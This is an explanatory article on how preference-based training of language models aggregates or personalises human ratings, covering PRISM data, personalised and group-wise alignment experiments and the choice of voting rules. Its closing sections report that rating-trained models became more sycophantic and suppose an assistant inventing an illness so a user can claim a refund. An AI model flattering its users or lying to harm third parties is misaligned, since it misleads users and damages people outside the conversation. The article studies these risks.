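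No model came close to pleasing everyone. The most popular one among Americans was the first choice 45 percent of the time when shown with three others, compared with 25 percent by chance. Part of this disagreement has causes other than conflicting values. Some participants gave the same answer very different scores, and Kirk and colleagues found that people also reacted to length, formatting and refusals. The sample was limited to English-speaking online workers, who were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

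### A model for each person

One response is to give each person their own model, but there is little data per person. *EXACT* (2026) reports that PRISM has about 20 comparisons per participant. In its experiment, reward models fitted separately to each of ten participants did little better than guessing, predicting 50 to 59 percent of choices correctly depending on the underlying language model.

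Newer methods share information between people. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the PRISM ratings with a personalised form of direct preference optimisation. This method places ten learned vectors before each prompt, as if they were extra words. Each person's vectors are a weighted mixture of a shared set, so only the weights are personal. For comparison, the researchers trained a version on everyone's pooled ratings and gave other Llama models a written description of the user. The 530 returning participants then compared the models.

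| Model | Favourite after first reply | Rating compared with original | Weekly price compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Ratings are out of 100, and the prices are what people said they would pay for a subscription. Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people. Personalising added 1.5 points, but after a full conversation, participants did not rank the personalised model first significantly more often than the pooled one. The descriptions did badly mainly because they led to shorter replies, and might work better with stronger models.

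Small average gains can matter to the people who receive them. If the airline books B for everyone, travellers are on average $76 better off than if it books A for everyone. Booking each person's preferred flight raises this to $88. The extra $12 on average comes entirely from the larger group, whose members each gain $20.

### A guarantee for every group

Learning preferences by group is a middle course between learning them for each person and for the whole population, and each group has more data than one person. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed an algorithm for groups that overlap, such as parents and people over 50. It keeps a probability distribution over possible answers for each group, and it answers each user from a mixture of their groups' distributions. After each comparison a user makes, it updates the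 distributions for all of that user's groups. With enough data, each group gets the same guarantee on distortion that Nash learning gives the population as a whole.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They gave it one simulated choice per person and used the ratings to calculate how well it served six groups.

| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
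|---|---|
| Group algorithm | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |
| Group algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Learning a single policy for everyone raised average utility but gave the worst-served group less utility than randomly chosen coffees would have. The researchers selected the groups partly using a held-out sample of the ratings, and choosing among four coffees is a much simpler problem than producing open-ended text. The guarantee also covers only groups named in advance.

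### Choosing the rule openly

A developer who keeps one model for everybody can still choose the aggregation rule deliberately. In the heart transplant study, the researchers scaled each participant's weights to sum to one before averaging them, so nobody gained influence by feeling more strongly. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote among raters before fitting the reward model. This step can look like data cleaning, but with unlimited data it replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule. Developers can instead fit a few reward models that together reproduce the population's split. For the airline, one model would have v at $40 and a weight of 60 percent, and another would have v at $100 and a weight of 40 percent. The assistant could then show a new customer both flights.

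Public input moves the decision about whose preferences to learn to an earlier stage. In Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic project, members of the public contributed to the written principles used to train a language model. Other projects, such as the Habermas machine, use AI to help a group find a statement that its members can support. Kirk and colleagues expect that people who deliberate together may reach different conclusions from people who answer alone. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a list of principles is also the product of some voting rule. Someone still has to decide what happens when two principles conflict.

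### Flattery and harm to other people

Personalisation assumes that satisfying a user's preferences is good for the user. In *PRISM-X*, both kinds of training on ratings made the model more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, by about half a point on ten-point scales. Participants favoured both traits, and this held after the researchers adjusted for length. A personal model could learn which kind of flattery works on its user, but the experiment doesn't show that it would, since the pooled model was trained on the same ratings and also became more flattering. Halpern and colleagues add that a model fitted to one person's views may narrow what that person reads and reinforce their beliefs.

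A model that does exactly what its user wants can also harm someone else. Suppose a traveller wants the assistant to invent an illness so that she can claim a refund. She would rate the result highly, but the airline, which pays the refund, contributes no ratings to her reward model. With pooled ratings, other people's objections might at least count against the lie. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences in PRISM may conflict with other people's interests, and ask whether to limit what counts as legitimate feedback. *PRISM-X* cites evidence that sycophantic models make their users less considerate towards others, a harm that the users' ratings would not capture.

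Pooling doesn't reliably protect outsiders either, because the people an answer affects may not be among the raters. A developer can forbid the false refund claim with a rule that ratings can't override. But the developer sets that rule using their own judgement, and the airline's customers have no more say in it than they had in the choice between Borda and Copeland.
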